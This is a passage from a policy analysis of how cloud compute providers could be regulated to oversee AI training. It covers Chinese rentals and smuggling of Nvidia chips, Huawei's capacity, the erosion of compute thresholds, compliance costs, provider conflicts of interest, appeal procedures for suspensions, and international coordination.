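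The 60% increase is less certain than the figure of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, because it also depends on how much compute China has without rentals. An increase of 60% implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without rentals. That total is about 1.8 million by ChinaTalk's figures and about 3.6 million by the Institute's, so the same rentals would add 37% or 19%.

Cloud companies could settle much of this by disclosing what share of their compute serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers for that figure, and none would give it. A duty to report it would be useful even if no provider ever refused a customer.

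Long-distance signal delay does not seem to stop Chinese firms from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also gives it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips in a training job must exchange results quickly with one another, but the engineer who starts the job can be in another country, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in South-East Asia. A better reason for doubt is that the million or so chips are spread over many sites, so no customer can use them all for one job.

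### The first weeks of the November rule

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, describes the rule's early effects. It cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) adds that the research firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

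That is a strong reaction to a rule that was two weeks old and gives existing services until February to get a licence. But much of the evidence is second-hand, and some suppliers may only be waiting for licences. The chip sales also do not mean that less computation will take place, because another customer will use the chips. Moving them to another customer is enough for a rule about China, but it would not be enough for a rule about dangerous training.

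According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may now train their models at home and run them abroad. The rule makes this attractive because its per-site limit restricts training much more than inference.

Some of the work may not need to move. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. If a Brazilian company runs a published Chinese model on rented chips, the rule's limit doesn't apply because the customer is Brazilian. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

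Smuggling is worse for the US government than renting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is almost the same as King's lower bound for rentals. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.2 million H100s, if each uses 1.25 kilowatts as in an H100 cluster.

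Part of their evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China records where servers were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, and China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, account for some of the gap. But the servers that arrived through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is hard to explain without AI chips.

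Nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled rack there. If the November rule led many renters to turn to smugglers, the United States would therefore have less control over their computation than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security could reduce this risk by actually granting some licences for rentals.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace them

China has plenty of electricity for new data centres but is short of advanced chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

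Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The paper projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Replacing 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would take about eight more sites like Horinger. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so it would take about 880,000 of them:

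670,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 880,000

Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so it would need to make nearly that many again, on top of what its existing customers want. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei has brought its next training chip forward to early 2027, but Epoch AI, cited by ServerNews, considers a shortage of fast memory the main limit on production. While that shortage lasts, higher Chinese demand can't increase the supply of Chinese chips by much.

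For the next year or two, a well-enforced limit on rentals would probably reduce how much computing Chinese developers can do, unless smuggling grew enough to replace the lost capacity.

### Developers that are not Chinese

A developer in Britain or Canada that wanted to avoid American oversight would have few other providers to choose from. King attributes about 80% of the world's advanced AI compute to American cloud providers. That share may be too high, since it appears to include a residual group of Nvidia customers, some of which could be foreign. But if a duty on American companies also applied to their data centres abroad, it would still cover most of the machines such a developer could rent.

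The developer could instead build its own data centre, but that takes much longer than renting, and the developer would still have to buy chips from a supplier, which would know about the order. The bigger gap is for companies that already own their machines, which Heim and colleagues would close by applying the same duties to internal use. Without that provision, a law on cloud providers would give the richest developers, who are the most able to train dangerous models, a reason to stop renting.

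### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

Most proposals for provider duties apply only above a fixed amount of compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average. It dropped 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

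These figures measure the cost of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper. The computation needed to train an equally able model may fall more slowly. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today and shows how many operations an equally able model would take later, first if that number fell as fast as Epoch AI's cost figure and then if it fell threefold a year, an invented rate.

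| Years from now | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The model would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 in about 11 months at the faster rate, or a little over two years at the slower rate.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A government that wants to watch the most advanced developers should raise the threshold as their models grow, but one that wants to know about every model able to help with a cyberattack, for example, would have to lower it every year. After three years at the slower rate, 760 H100s could train the model in under five months. The duties would then cover hundreds of ordinary customers, and the objections about cost and privacy would become much stronger.

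A threshold therefore works better as a warning than as a way to keep an ability out of reach. The first developer to build a dangerous model will usually need a lot of compute, and a report on that run gives others time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap to develop. That time may be short. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress found that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that China's best models are only about 6.5 months behind. The Institute attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a larger model's outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and acts against distillation.

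### What compliance costs a small cloud

Duties on providers also affect competition among them, because part of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips, most of them far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose a programme of customer checks costs $1 million a year, roughly what one member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected to spend on setting one up. Suppose also that a cloud rents out all its H100s, all year, for $2 per chip-hour. A cloud with 760 chips would earn:

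760 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $13 million

| Cloud | H100s | Yearly revenue | Share spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just large enough to reach the November rule's limit | 760 | $13 million | 7.5% |
| Just large enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a year | 8,000 | $140 million | 0.7% |
| Very large | 1,000,000 | $17.5 billion | 0.006% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest cloud spends more than a thousand times as much as the largest on checking customers. It would probably pay less than $1 million, since it has only a few big customers to check, but its share would still be much higher. A threshold of 10^26 operations solves most of this problem by exempting any cloud too small to host a run of that size. The November rule's threshold is much lower, so it burdens small firms more. They could share the cost of a common verification service, provided that each remained responsible for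 acting on the results.

Export rules can favour large American companies more directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years. American cloud companies could apply for a status that let them build beyond the caps, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That rule is gone, but the November rule's exemption for American-owned companies gives them a similar, smaller advantage. These companies are also well placed to buy the chips that operators in South-East Asia are trying to sell.

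Model developers can gain too. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants the US government to tighten controls on the compute available to them. It warns that Chinese models could otherwise come close to the most advanced American ones by 2028. Its argument may be right, but officials should ask for evidence from people who would not profit from the policy.

### Providers that compete with their customers

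Google has a conflict of interest because it develops the Gemini models and is one of the two main suppliers of compute to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own AI chips alone are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. OpenAI depends mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

A provider that also develops models, as Google does, could be too lenient with its own model team and too strict with a rival. Suppose Anthropic ordered another 100,000 chips, and the law required Google to ask what they were for. If Anthropic answered honestly, its competitor would learn roughly when a new model was coming and how large it would be. If Google then took two months over its checks, the delay would set Anthropic back seriously, because the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones. An outsider could hardly tell whether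 Google was being careful or obstructive.

A provider that owns part of a developer has the opposite temptation, to keep the developer's account open, because suspending it would cost the provider money as both a supplier and a shareholder.

Heim and colleagues noted that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these relationships, but expected provider duties to have little effect on competition because the duties would cover so few companies. That reasoning addresses the concern about small clouds but not the one about conflicts of interest, because the few customers covered would be the provider's most important rivals.

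One ordinary remedy is for the provider to keep its compliance staff separate from its model developers and forbid them to share customers' plans. The law could also set a deadline for completing checks. A customer that competes with its provider could send its explanation directly to the regulator, so that the provider would report only the chips and hours it billed. The provider's own training runs need an outside inspector, because even a separate compliance staff would still work for the company.

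### The power to cut off a customer

A law that makes providers cut off customers on government orders also concentrates power in the government. If American companies own 80% of the world's advanced compute, the US government could stop most large AI projects outside China. IAPS, which supports regulating remote access, warns that too broad a law could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

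The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows how quickly such a power can take effect. IAPS explains that the letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users and gave no technical definition of what it restricted. Anthropic still stopped foreign access to the two models. A company that depends on the government for export licences has good reason to comply with an order before contesting it, even if it thinks the order exceeds the law.

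A fair procedure would begin by notifying the customer. Secrecy makes sense when a compute provider reports a suspicious order, as it does for banks, but much less sense once the provider has switched off the machines. By then the customer knows that something has happened and needs to know why in order to respond. The notice should state the rule and the evidence, leaving out only what would endanger an investigation.

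Appeals against suspension orders have to be fast. At $2 per chip-hour, a suspended customer renting 30,000 chips loses about $1.4 million of computing time a day. If the suspension was a mistake, a ten-day appeal would cost more than $14 million, and the law should specify who pays. The first appeal could go to an official outside the agency that gave the order, with a right to go to court afterwards. For orders under export law, Congress would have to provide that right explicitly.

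The order should also stop no more than necessary. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume an interrupted run and lose little except time. Cutting off a finished model could immediately disrupt hospitals and businesses that use it. A government could therefore suspend a training run first and hear the appeal within days, but it should normally give notice before shutting down a service that people rely on.

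### What countries would have to agree on

Countries would first need a common measure. The European Union counts the operations used to train a model, the November rule counts the chips available to a customer at one time, and Egan and Heim would count a customer's total chip-hours. A developer could stay below each of these limits while doing more computation than any of the governments intended. The countries would also need to be able to revise the threshold every year, since a treaty that took five years to amend would soon be out of date.

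Countries would have to share some records, because a customer that splits its work between Japan and Malaysia may look small in both. Privacy law makes this difficult. Heim and colleagues warn that foreign governments may also stop buying from American clouds if they think oversight gives Washington access to their data. Sharing only the names of very large customers and the amount of compute they use would reduce both problems. If one country's check also counted in the others, small providers would save money.

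The group must include the countries where the machines are, not only America's closest allies. CNAS (2025), a security policy think tank, recommends enforcing export controls with allies and developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also recommends safeguards to keep those two countries from overtaking the United States in compute. Both would be hard to persuade, because they would be policing customers for a partner that intends to stay ahead of them. Malaysia and Indonesia would also lose rental income, and would probably want guaranteed access to chips in return.

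They would also want to know that American policy will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that the United States will take a middle path between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. A country that turned away Chinese tenants this year would look foolish if Washington licensed the same tenants next year as part of a trade deal.

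Whether an agreement has to include China depends on what the agreement is for. Countries can work together to limit Chinese computing power without including China, but an agreement to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model has to include it, because China has its own chips and data centres, which no foreign provider can cut off.
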